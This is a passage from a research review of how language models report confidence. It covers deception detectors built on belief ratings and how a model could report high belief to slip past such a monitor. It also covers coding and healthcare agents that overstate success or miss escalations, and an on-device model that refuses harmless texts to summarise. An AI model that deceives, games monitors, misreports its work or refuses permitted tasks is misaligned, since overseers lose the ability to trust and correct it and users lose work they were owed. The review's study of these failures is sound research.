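| Qwen, MASK | 0.864 | 0.723 | 0.797 |
| GLM, DeceptionBench | 0.716 | 0.558 | 0.867 |
| GLM, MASK | 0.825 | 0.649 | 0.850 |
| GPT-OSS, DeceptionBench | 0.600 | 0.504 | 0.886 |
| GPT-OSS, MASK | 0.677 | 0.543 | 0.834 |
| Qwen, ThoughtCrime | – | – | 0.951 |
| GLM, ThoughtCrime | – | – | 0.978 |
| GPT-OSS, ThoughtCrime | – | – | 0.992 |

The paper's abstract reports scores up to 0.99 for instructed deception and 0.89 for emergent deception (the best emergent score in its table is 0.884). Belief detected deception better than commitment in every comparison. For Qwen and GLM, it also did better than the gap between the two in all four comparisons, so subtracting belief from commitment adds nothing to detection there.

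The 0.99 is weaker evidence than it looks, because any measure that distinguishes prompts requesting a falsehood from the other prompts would score close to 1 on ThoughtCrime. GPT-OSS gave no deceptive answers there with the neutral and persuasive prompts, and at least 98% of its answers to the falsehood prompts were deceptive. The same model's score for emergent deception on DeceptionBench was 0.600, with a 95% interval that reaches down to 0.5.

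The emergent scores may also be somewhat too high, because the labels aren't fully independent of the ratings. GPT-5 Nano read the model's reasoning when assigning labels, and models sometimes choose their ratings in that reasoning. In one example in the paper, GPT-OSS's reasoning about a conspiracy article includes the phrase "almost certainly incorrect", which is the belief category it then reported. The belief rating adds little for a monitor that can read such reasoning, and is more useful when a provider hides the reasoning.

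The most important limitation is that the models had no reason to hide their low belief. If low reported belief got an answer blocked, a model trained to get its answers accepted could learn to report high belief, much as the agent in the last section overstated its chances when this could earn it a fee.

### Do confident answers persuade people?

A user normally sees only the answer, so a false answer that the model defends firmly could do more harm than a hesitant one. The researchers showed participants pairs of deceptive answers to the same question, without the ratings, and asked which was more likely to influence their thinking or decision. Participants chose the answer with higher commitment in 78% of comparisons.

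That is 37 of 47 choices (95% interval 64% to 89%), after the researchers excluded pairs with equal commitment and four judgments that both answers were equally convincing. In each pair, one answer came from the original Qwen and the other from a fine-tuned version, so readers may have chosen based on some other difference in style. In a separate test, commitment correlated at only 0.32 with how confident an answer sounded to readers.

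An experiment on lie detection seems to suggest the opposite. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were truthful. Each account came with a score from a fictitious AI lie detector, from −50 (certainly deceptive) to 50 (certainly truthful), and participants answered on the same scale. The more confident the AI's score was, the further participants' answers were from it, especially when the score indicated deception.

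This could happen even if confidence didn't put people off. Suppose someone ignores the AI and always answers 20, a mild lean towards trusting people. Their answer is 25 points away from an AI score of −5 and 65 points away from −45, but only 15 points away from a score of 5 and 25 points away from 45. The distance grows with the AI's confidence, and grows most for accusations.

The clearer result is that people who saw scores from the more accurate version of the AI reached an AUROC of only 0.76, while that version reached 0.90 on its own.

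The two experiments are compatible because they tested different things. One group read persuasive prose with no number, and the other saw a number indicating that somebody was lying, with no explanation. A firm tone could persuade readers even if a displayed confidence score doesn't. If so, a warning that an answer is "95% likely to be deceptive" may not undo the effect of the answer's tone.

### How instructions and training raise commitment

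Asking for persuasive answers often raised commitment. When Qwen gave deceptive answers to both the neutral and the persuasive prompt, its commitment was higher with the persuasive prompt, by 0.17 on DeceptionBench and 0.11 on MASK. Its belief also rose by 0.12 on MASK, so a seemingly harmless instruction to sound confident could make deception harder to detect.

Asking for maximum certainty had a larger effect. Compared with the credible-falsehood prompt, the inflated prompt raised average commitment in deceptive answers for every model on every benchmark. For Qwen on ThoughtCrime, commitment rose from 0.438 to 0.850, while belief fell slightly from 0.073 to 0.054.

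Belief may have stayed low partly because of how the ratings were labeled. The inflated prompt told the model to report the highest confidence category it could justify. The required output labeled commitment "Confidence" and belief "Truth Confidence", so the model may have applied the instruction only to commitment. None of the five prompts asked for a high belief rating by name, as someone trying to evade this check would.

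Training that doesn't mention confidence can still raise commitment. After Qwen was fine-tuned on about 22,000 ethical dilemmas with the unethical option as the target answer, its commitment under the neutral prompt rose by about 0.10 on both DeceptionBench and MASK, while its average belief hardly changed. Among the DeceptionBench items where both the original and fine-tuned models were deceptive, the share of answers in the top two commitment categories rose from 5% to 40%.

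The fine-tuned model could still recognise its deceptive answers. When the researchers showed it such answers from DeceptionBench and asked if they were deceptive, it answered yes 99% of the time, compared with 95% for the original model. But when they asked which of two of its own answers, one deceptive and one not, it would be more likely to write, it chose the deceptive one 74% of the time, up from 31%. Some other altered models report high belief in their false answers as well, so checking for low belief can't detect those answers.

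### Models that were more confident when they made things up

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, found the opposite pattern in models from four open families, which tended to report higher confidence in fabrications than in correct answers. The AUROC was between 0.28 and 0.36, so when a correct answer was paired with a fabrication, the fabrication had the higher confidence roughly two thirds of the time. Accepting the most confident answers would have been worse than choosing at random.

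The questions covered common facts, strange but true facts (wombats produce cube-shaped droppings), plausible inventions such as a syndrome with a made-up name, obvious inventions, and things nobody could know. Confidence was highest on the plausible inventions, moderate on facts and lower on unknowable questions. The paper doesn't give the number of questions or separate results for each model in this test, so it is hard to judge how robust the finding is.

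Mason and Anand also argue that nobody can reliably verify a model's honesty from its text alone, and that a monitor needs signals from inside the model. Their first proof considers a question about a 2021 study by a Dr Yamamoto. If the study exists, an honest model should report its conclusion, and if it doesn't, the model should abstain. The model sees the same question either way. Suppose it must do the right thing with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ in both cases. The probabilities of answering and abstaining then add up to at least

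$$2(1-\varepsilon)$$

which is more than 1 if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.5, and that is impossible.

The proof is valid, but it doesn't predict that confidence will be highest on fabrications. It assumes that the same model faces both possible worlds. In practice, a model's training data come from the world it is in, so a model trained where the study exists may have read about it. The proof also concerns a choice between answering and abstaining. A model that can't tell whether the study exists could still report 30% confidence, which would be well calibrated if it answered 30% of such questions correctly.

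### What could explain the conflict

The wording of the question probably explains only a small part of this result. Mason and Anand asked "How confident are you in this answer?", which a model could read as asking about either belief or commitment. In *Confidently Deceptive*, using commitment instead of belief lowered the AUROC for emergent deception by 0.10 to 0.18. But the AUROC never fell below 0.5, so even if the models took the question to be about commitment, that wouldn't explain scores of 0.28 to 0.36.

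The mix of questions could explain much more. Suppose a model states 0.7 for every fact it gets right, 0.9 for every plausible invention and 0.4 for every unknowable question, and that all its answers to the last two kinds are false. A right answer then outranks a false one only if the false one is about something unknowable. If a share $s$ of the false answers are plausible inventions,

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - s$$

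An AUROC between 0.28 and 0.36 means that 64% to 72% of the false answers are plausible inventions. If only 30% of them were, the same model would score 0.70 and its confidence would look useful. On ordinary questions, stated confidence is usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones, as it was in Del and colleagues' mathematics tests.

The two papers also study different kinds of false answer. GPT-5 Nano's instructions ruled out ordinary mistakes, so the deceptive answers are mostly ones where the model seemed to recognise that it was misleading someone. A model that invents symptoms for a non-existent syndrome may not recognise that they are false, so it would have no low belief to report. This explains why low reported belief might fail to detect fabrications, but that alone would give an AUROC near 0.5, not far below it.

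Mason and Anand suggest that training rewards fluent text, and that models produce inventions more fluently than obscure facts. That is plausible, but their confidence test doesn't show it. I suspect that a model's lack of knowledge removes the useful signal, and that the mix of questions reverses it. Someone could test this by asking the same models to report both belief and commitment, on falsehoods they tell knowingly and on invented topics they know nothing about.

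Researchers can't always tell whether a model knows its answer is false. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A model that plays a deceptive character may only be following instructions. A prompt can also change what a model treats as true, in which case a false answer with high reported belief would be sincere. Low reported belief fits one workaround they discuss, which is to look for statements the model itself considers false instead of trying to prove that it intends to deceive. They think this helps but doesn't solve the problem, because researchers still have to establish what the model believes.

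### Why a high AUROC doesn't supply a cut-off

AUROC measures only the order of the ratings, so it doesn't determine where to put a cut-off. Someone who had studied only Qwen might choose 0.578, halfway between its average belief in deceptive answers and in other answers on DeceptionBench. GLM's average for deceptive answers was 0.582, just above this cut-off, and GPT-OSS's was 0.780.

The level can also change between two models from the same developer. On MASK, average belief in deceptive answers was 0.21 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.57 for the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The newer model's average for other answers was 0.92, so low belief may still be a useful warning, but at a different level. (It gave only 27 deceptive answers with usable ratings.)

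Even for a single model, the level of reported belief depends on how it is measured. In the fresh conversations, GLM gave its deceptive DeceptionBench answers an average belief of 0.56, but the average probability that it would call the same answers "True" rather than "False" was 0.89.

Results from the fresh conversations show how one fixed rule would perform. The rule flags an answer if the model puts it in the lowest belief category, below 0.10. The last column assumes that 1% of answers are deceptive:

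| Model and benchmark | Deceptive answers flagged | Other answers flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MASK | 69% | 6% | 10% |
| GLM, MASK | 60% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen, DeceptionBench | 34% | 8% | 4% |
| GLM, DeceptionBench | 26% | 4% | 6% |
| GPT-OSS, DeceptionBench | 26% | 14% | 2% |

The same rule catches 69% of deceptive answers in one case and 26% in another. In every row, at least nine in ten flags are false because so few answers are deceptive.

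A company could try to set a new cut-off for each model that flags no more than 5% of trusted answers, but ten categories may be too coarse for this. Qwen puts 8% of its non-deceptive DeceptionBench answers in the lowest category, so even flagging only that category exceeds the limit. The company would need a finer scale or a second signal to separate the answers within that category.

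## Coding and healthcare agents that decide when to ask a human

Unlike the agent that earned a fee for each delegated task, many agents have no incentive to exaggerate their confidence, but it still determines which work a person checks. A coding agent either submits a change to a program or asks for a review, and a healthcare agent either drafts a reply to a patient's message or passes the case to a clinician. If the agent's confidence is too high, its errors go unchecked even though nobody has tampered with the score.

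### The escalation rule as expected cost

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, arrive at Chow's rule from the first section, with both costs written out. If a review costs $c_\ell$ and acting on a wrong answer costs $c_w$, an agent that is right with probability $p$ should escalate when

$$p < 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}$$

If an error costs five times as much as a review, the agent should ask a human whenever the chance of an error exceeds 20%, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.80.

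Suppose an agent reports 0.95 confidence on cases that it gets right only 70% of the time, and each error counts as a loss equal to five reviews. At that confidence, the expected loss from acting is 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 reviews per case, which is less than one review, so the agent acts. The true expected loss is 0.30 × 5 = 1.5 reviews. Over 1,000 such cases, the 300 errors equal a loss of 1,500 reviews, while reviewing every case would have taken 1,000.

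A cut-off above 0.95 would catch these cases, but also those where 0.95 is accurate. Reviewing a case accurately scored 0.95 wastes the equivalent of 0.75 of a review, while reviewing one that should have scored 0.70 saves 0.5. The higher cut-off is therefore worthwhile only if more than 60% of the cases scored 0.95 should have scored 0.70.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also prove that the expected cost rises with the size of a constant bias. An agent whose estimates are all too high by $\mu$ in effect uses a threshold of $0.80-\mu$. If the true chances range evenly from 0 to 1, the avoidable cost per case, measured in reviews, is

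$$\int_{0.80-\mu}^{0.80}\bigl(5(1-p)-1\bigr)\,dp = \frac{5}{2}\mu^2$$

A bias of 0.05 costs about 0.006 reviews per case, which hardly matters. A bias of 0.25 costs 0.156, or 25 times as much.

### Coding agents before, during and after the work

Real coding agents can have larger biases than that. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 software tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark that uses tests to check whether a change works. A separate agent running the same model estimated the chance of success, either before the work, when it could read the code but not run or change it, or afterwards, when it could see the finished change. In another version, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

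| Model | Succeeded | Gap before | Gap after | Gap after bug search | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | +0.35 | +0.39 | +0.26 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | +0.77 | +0.55 | +0.40 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | +0.37 | +0.34 | +0.20 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

In the paper's headline example, Gemini's estimates after the work averaged a 77% chance of success, but it succeeded on only 22% of tasks. Its estimates before the work were even worse, averaging 99%, which left almost no room to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones.

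If accepting a faulty change is as bad as doing five reviews, these scores would be a poor way to decide which changes to review. Most of Gemini's estimates after the work were close to 100%, but only about 20% of those changes worked, so accepting one without review would be about as bad, on average, as doing four reviews. When only 22% to 35% of changes work, a team would do better to review every change unless the scores can pick out a group that works at least 80% of the time. That is unlikely with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58.

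Surprisingly, all three models ranked tasks slightly better before the work, when they had less information. In one case, the estimate before the work was 45% because the agent would have to know the exact name of a browser setting. The reviewing agent then saw a plausible change and gave it 82%, but the change failed. An agent that sees finished work may focus on how reasonable it looks. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) offers the related explanation that an agent already committed to an action tends to justify it. The difference could also be chance, since the 95% intervals for GPT's AUROC overlap, running from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it.

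Estimates during the work were no more useful. Claude's average confidence fell from 0.58 a quarter of the way through to 0.37 at halfway and 0.17 at three quarters. By then it was underconfident, since its actual success rate was 0.27, but its average rose to 0.61 when it reviewed the finished change. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on the tasks it went on to solve (by 0.46) than on those it failed (by 0.38), so a steeper fall was not a sign of failure. The falls in GPT's and Gemini's confidence had no significant relationship with the outcome.

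In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found a different trend on another set of coding tasks. They asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after every tool call, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. The results may differ because Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues had a second agent read the record of it. A team that wants to stop failing runs early would therefore need to test its own set-up.

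Barkan and colleagues also asked models to estimate how likely they were to succeed before attempting each of 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model was overconfident, though most ranked the tasks better than chance. Claude was the only one of the three model families tested in which more capable models tended to make better forecasts.

### Asking the agent to look for bugs

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs first gave the smallest gap for every model. The share of failed tasks given a success estimate of 0.70 or higher fell from 72% to 45%. In one example, a one-line fix failed after the ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of success. The bug-searching reviewer gave it 25% because it noticed that a later step would still drop the new field. The extra search raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

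For GPT, however, the instruction mostly lowered every estimate by the same amount. Its confidence fell by 0.11 on changes that worked and by 0.12 on changes that didn't. Subtracting a constant would have the same effect. When Kaddour and colleagues instead rescaled GPT's ordinary estimates, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search.

Rescaling doesn't improve the ranking, though, so most of the rescaled estimates are probably near GPT's average success rate of 35%, and the cost rule would send nearly every change to a person.

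The bug search may have helped more with the other two models, whose confidence fell further on failures than on successes. Gemini's fell by 0.18 on failures and 0.05 on successes, and Claude's by 0.16 and 0.08. Neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini and p = 0.09 for Claude), but with only 22 successes for Gemini, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

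### Newer agents and other tasks

Those models are about a year old. Later tests still find most agents overconfident, but not all. *AgentTime* (2026) compared the scores that coding agents gave their own programs with the scores from hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rated themselves 20 percentage points too high on average. GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself scores in the mid-90s on several runs that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work, and gave 86% to two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. An underconfident agent is likely to request unnecessary human reviews rather than let errors through.

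In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents on long, specialised tasks overestimated their own scores on average, and the error shrank when they received more information about the task.

The most encouraging figures for current models come from household tasks in a simulator. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 100 tasks, sometimes making an action fail or knocking an object out of place. Confidence scores given before the work began had an ECE of 0.14 to 0.55, so the raw scores would be unsafe with a fixed cut-off. But their AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.87, well above what Kaddour and colleagues found. A simple rescaling fitted on other tasks lowered ECE to between 0.07 and 0.13.

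The higher AUROC may be partly due to the mix of tasks, which ranged from single gestures such as waving to jobs with several goals. An agent could rank these fairly well just by giving longer jobs lower scores. The software tasks were probably more similar in difficulty.

Yang and colleagues also show how an error can spread within a task. When an agent wrongly reported that its last action had made progress, its confidence in finishing the whole task tended to rise, though less than after real progress. In one run, an agent dropped a piece of bread, took its empty hand to mean it had eaten the bread, and reported progress with 88% confidence.

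Good calibration on exam questions doesn't guarantee good calibration on tasks like these. Claude Opus 4.5 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.14 in the multiple-choice test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, but 0.37 on Kaddour and colleagues' software tasks when it reported its confidence after attempting them. Difficulty could explain much of this gap. Claude answered about 75% of the questions correctly and succeeded on 27% of the software tasks, so reporting confidence of around 0.6 on both would produce a much larger error on the software tasks.

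### Healthcare agents that miss the cases they should escalate

Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, tested whether agents notice when a routine case stops being routine. They wrote 40 scenarios, worded each in two ways, and made five versions of each wording, for 400 cases. The clean version contains everything the agent needs. The other four either remove an important fact or add an outdated summary, a contradiction, or a warning sign that arrives after the request.

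The agent must answer, ask for clarification, abstain or escalate to a human, and the right choice can change between versions of the same request. For a thyroid prescription refill, the agent should answer if the record is complete and ask for the dose if it is missing. If the patient then reports palpitations, tremor and weight loss, the agent should escalate.

Five open models, with 1.7 to 9.7 billion parameters, received instructions to check for such problems and to report their confidence honestly. These are their results on the 320 test cases, of which 100 required escalation:

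| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, contradiction | Escalations missed | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.91 | 0.00 | 97% | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.91 | 0.12 | 46% | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.97 | 0.78 | 32% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.70 | 0.41 | 90% | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.53 | 0.84 | 48% | 0.16 | 0.71 |

A hospital that tested only clean cases would probably choose one of the Qwen models, but the smallest of these missed nearly every escalation. Mean stated confidence was between 0.83 and 0.95 and hardly differed between right and wrong decisions, so it gave little warning of errors.

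Part of the difficulty is that a model can be highly confident about a case it should escalate. One request was for extra potassium, when the morning's reading was low but a newer, possibly faulty one was high. Gemma identified the danger in its written reason, but abstained with a confidence of 0.95 instead of escalating. A rule that escalates only low-confidence cases would miss this one.

Zheng and colleagues also tuned a rule to override the models' choices based only on confidence. The tuned rule changed no decisions for any of the five models. The way the benchmark scores decisions may partly explain this result, which otherwise looks like strong evidence that the confidence scores were useless.

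The benchmark takes away 5 points for a missed escalation and 1 for an unnecessary one, and it also awards 1 point for every correct choice. If a case needs escalation with probability $q$, the two options are worth

$$\text{escalate: } q-(1-q) = 2q-1 \qquad\qquad \text{don't escalate: } (1-q)-5q = 1-6q$$

Escalating is better when $q$, the probability that a case needs escalation, is above 25%. The cost rule's 20% doesn't apply here because the benchmark penalizes escalation only when it is unnecessary and rewards correct choices. Since 31% of the test cases needed escalation, an agent that couldn't tell the cases apart should have escalated all of them. Doing so would have scored −0.375 per case, compared with −0.819 for Qwen3-1.7B and −0.688 for Llama.

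A confidence rule can escalate everything if its cut-off is above all of the model's scores. In the cases used for tuning, the share that needed escalation was even higher, at 30 out of 80, so this cut-off should have performed much better than the others for the two weakest models. The search apparently never tried one that high. The tuned rule therefore failed partly because of the search, and the AUROCs are better evidence about the scores. By that measure, the scores range from no better than guessing to moderately useful.

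The instructions to check for problems had mixed effects as well. Compared with a neutral prompt, they reduced Qwen3.5-9B's missed escalations from 48% to 32% but raised Gemma's from 36% to 48%, because Gemma began to ask for clarification in cases that needed a clinician. (A rule based on warning phrases missed fewer cases for every model, but its detectors recognised none of 30 paraphrases.)

This benchmark is weak evidence of how a leading model would perform in a hospital. One author decided the right action for every case, no clinician checked those labels, and the test cases come from only 32 scenarios. Larger models may also give more useful scores, although GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 still needed a lot of clinician review in the patient-record audits described earlier.

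### Sensible choices based on poor estimates

An agent that acts when it should have asked a human may have estimated its chance of success badly, or it may have made a poor choice despite a good estimate. Barkan and colleagues tried to separate these two causes by offering models a series of nine contracts, each for a short programming task. Before accepting or declining each contract, the model estimated its chance of success. It earned $1 for a correct program and lost $1 for a wrong one. The model could solve half of the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the ones it could solve would earn an average of $0.50 per contract offered.

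The decisions were broadly consistent with the estimates. For each model, Barkan and colleagues looked for a threshold above which it accepted contracts and below which it declined them, and let the threshold vary with the model's earnings so far. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all of the decisions. The models were also somewhat cautious and tended to accept only at better than even odds.

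The models overestimated their chances of success, so they accepted contracts that they then failed. Failing didn't fully correct this. After eight contracts, with the results of the accepted ones still visible, all the models still predicted success more than half the time. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half of the contracts, and its profit rose, even though it got no better at ranking the tasks.

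This supports the view that the estimates are the weak point, but each model wrote its estimate and then its decision on the same line, so it may have chosen a decision to match the estimate. When Ghosh and colleagues asked for the two separately, small models often declined questions despite stating high confidence.

Consistent choices also may not reflect the user's costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models cases from records such as hotel bookings and loan applications, along with the accuracy of a simple prediction rule for each case. They estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. It was about 54% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, two models from the same developer. The prompt didn't mention costs, so neither figure is wrong. But replacing one model with the other could greatly change how many cases reach a company's staff, even if both models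 were equally accurate.

### Training an agent to escalate

Thresholds of this kind turn out to be easy to correct. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told the models that an error costs four times as much as an escalation, which puts the best threshold at 75%. They then measured how often the models' decisions followed the cost rule:

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No cost given, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
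| Cost given | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Cost given and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning did much better. Qwen3.5-9B was trained on worked examples that subtract the accuracy given in the prompt from 1 to get the error rate, multiply that by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result is above 1. The trained model followed this rule in at least 98% of decisions on every dataset and with every phrasing of the costs, including 100% on film recommendations, which were not in the training data.

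This is the strongest evidence that agents can learn when to escalate. A fairly small model can learn to apply a user's trade-off between errors and requests for help almost perfectly, and the skill carries over to a new subject.

However, the training didn't teach the model to judge its own accuracy, because the prompt supplied that figure. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed it, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly. It still chose correctly about 84% of the time across all cost ratios, because the exact figure doesn't matter at extreme ratios. If an error costs 50 times as much as a review, the threshold is 98%, and any figure between 75% and 85% leads to escalation. At a ratio of 4, where the threshold is 75%, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time. It would probably do just as badly at the ratio of 5 used earlier, because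 the threshold of 80% is in the middle of its made-up range.

So the confidence estimate has to come from somewhere else, or training has to improve it too. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains an agent's confidence at each step to predict whether the whole task will succeed, and reports that this can make a weak agent's confidence a reliable early signal. This extends the calibration rewards described earlier from single answers to long tasks.

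*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) analyses how much data an agent needs to estimate its chance of success. The agent keeps updating this estimate and asks a human to take over when continuing would cause a greater loss than handing over. With $n$ labelled runs, the bound on the extra loss from an imperfect estimate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the bound takes four times as many runs. The theory assumes that the signals at different steps are independent once the outcome is fixed. Yang and colleagues' results cast doubt on this assumption, because one false report of progress raised confidence in later steps.

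Agents have meanwhile become much better at another kind of escalation, asking for information that a request leaves out. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed three to five necessary details from each of a set of coding and database tasks, or made them vague. An agent could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about those details. Leading models of early 2026 solved 75% to 89% of the tasks with full information, but only 4% to 24% when they had to decide what to ask.

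Trinh and colleagues then trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward of 0.3 for each question that identified a real gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each one that didn't. Asking therefore has a positive expected reward whenever the question has more than a 25% chance of identifying a gap, and a bonus for finding more of the gaps adds to the incentive to ask. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks alone also improved its questions on coding tasks, and vice versa.

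By December 2026, the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 80% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 77%. The rise since the paper slightly overstates the progress, because Claude Opus 4.6 also went from 24% in the paper to 38% on the leaderboard, so the test conditions probably changed. But that 14-point difference is too small to explain most of the improvement.

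Agents apparently notice gaps in someone else's request more easily than mistakes in their own work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, series of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the previous one. The requests were complete, so the agents had nothing to ask. They submitted their work once their own tests passed, even when those tests had missed an error. In the same study, models asked to judge whether finished code was correct were right 53% of the time.

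On average, the agents completed 51% of the series. Even an agent that succeeds on 95% of single requests would complete 20 independent ones without a failure only $0.95^{20}$ = 36% of the time, so 51% is better than it sounds. Errors also made later work harder, as requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often. When agents learned from an outside check that a request had failed, but not why, and were allowed one repair attempt, the average rose to 59%. But the repairs also raised the share of series in which an agent broke something that had previously worked, by 3 to 9 percentage points.

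## An on-device language model whose confidence does not separate right from wrong

The coding agents in the last section sometimes got an outside check on their work. An app that runs a small language model on a phone usually has no such check, so the user sees whatever the model writes. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited the on-device model that Apple offers to app developers. The model's stated confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones, so they also looked for a replacement.

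The model has about 3 billion parameters, and developers reach it under the name SystemLanguageModel.default. Apple's own technical report covers a specialised version that outside developers can't use, so Pandey and colleagues tested the one they can ship. They used factual questions from two public sets (TriviaQA and Global-MMLU), 110 questions with a false premise, such as one about something that doesn't exist, and 310 harmless texts to summarise. Three open models of similar size got the same items:

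| Measure | Apple | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B | Ministral-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| ECE | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Factual answers that were wrong at 80% confidence or more | 67.9% | 66.0% | 35.7% | 54.3% |
| False premises answered at 80% confidence or more | 69.1% | 26.4% | 12.7% | 7.3% |
| Harmless texts refused | 18.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
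| Summaries supported by the text | 86.2% | 81.3% | 74.3% | 68.1% |

### Why no threshold helps

The Apple model's stated confidence on factual questions averaged 98.8%, with nearly every score at about 0.99. Its ECE of 0.70 therefore mostly reflects its accuracy, which was about 29%. Strict grading may have lowered that accuracy, since an answer had to match the reference almost exactly. The AUROC is better evidence against the scores. It was close to 0.5 for all four models, which means their scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

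Suppose an app gets 1,000 answers, of which 290 are right. The model gives 900 of them a score of 0.99 and the other 100 a score of 0.95, and 29% are right in both groups:

| Decision threshold | Answers shown | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1,000 | 290 | 710 | 29% |
| 0.97 | 900 | 261 | 639 | 29% |
| 0.995 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

Raising the threshold reduces the number of answers shown but doesn't make those answers more likely to be right. Recalibration wouldn't help, because it would give every answer the same score, 0.29.

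### Invented answers and needless refusals

The model declined or challenged 34 of the 110 false premises and confidently answered the other 76. It declined only one of 150 answerable control questions, so it wasn't generally cautious. The comparison with the other models may be a little unfair, because an invented answer counted only if the model stated at least 80% confidence. A model that invented answers just as often but stated 70% confidence would have looked better.

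When asked for summaries, the model had the opposite problem and refused 57 of the 310 texts. Switching on Apple's more permissive setting changed the outcome for only one text. Making the model more willing to answer might reduce these refusals, but would probably also lead to more invented answers.

Users would struggle to spot the errors themselves. Pandey and colleagues took 3,019 high-confidence answers and trained a classifier to separate right from wrong using 15 visible features, such as length and hedging. Its AUROC was 0.55, which they call equivalent to chance only because they count anything below 0.60 that way. The 95% interval, 0.525 to 0.571, excludes the chance value of 0.5, so there is a real signal, but it is too weak to be useful. Gemma's AUROC was slightly lower, at 0.542, which contradicts their statement that the Apple model's errors were the hardest to detect.

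The exact rates may be out of date. The audit didn't record which version of the model it tested, and Apple's *Foundation Models updates* lists a new model in February 2026, along with guardrails meant to block harmless content less often. Another new model comes with iOS 27. The model changes when people update their phones, so an app's users can have different versions at the same time, and its developer would need to test any threshold on each one.

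### Agreement among five answers

The audit's remedy is to ask the model the same question five times and withhold the answer if the five answers disagree too much. This needs no access to the model's internals. On trivia questions, agreement had an AUROC of 0.749, compared with 0.529 for stated confidence and 0.513 for response length. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the figures were 0.789, 0.519 and 0.680.

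Pandey and colleagues tuned the cut-off on separate questions and then tested it on 103 factual ones. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| | One answer | Five answers, with disagreements withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Answers shown | 103 | 29 |
| Right | 44 | 24 |
| Wrong | 59 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 42.7% | 82.8% |

The check removed 54 wrong answers but also about 20 right ones. The 82.8% is uncertain because it is based on only 29 answers, with a 95% interval of roughly 65% to 92%. ECE fell from 0.57 to 0.17 only because accuracy rose, as the model still stated almost 100% confidence in every answer.

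On a subset of 76 false premises, the approach reduced the number of confidently invented answers from 57 to 2. Withholding every answer would have reduced it to zero, and the approach also withheld 72% of answers to ordinary factual questions. It was therefore strict in general and may not have been especially good at recognising false premises.

Five answers take about five times as much computation as one, which costs battery life and time on a phone. An app could limit the check to important questions. It could also send the withheld questions to a larger model on a server, but this doesn't necessarily save money. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, work out when it does. If the small model answers $k$ times, a share $r$ of questions goes to the large model, and a large-model answer costs $\gamma$ times as much as a small-model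 one, the combination costs $k + r\gamma$ per question. Sending everything to the large model costs $\gamma$, so the combination is cheaper only when

$$\gamma > \frac{k}{1-r}$$

When the on-device model generates five answers per question and 72% of questions are forwarded, this setup is cheaper than always using the large model only if the large model costs at least about 18 times as much per answer.

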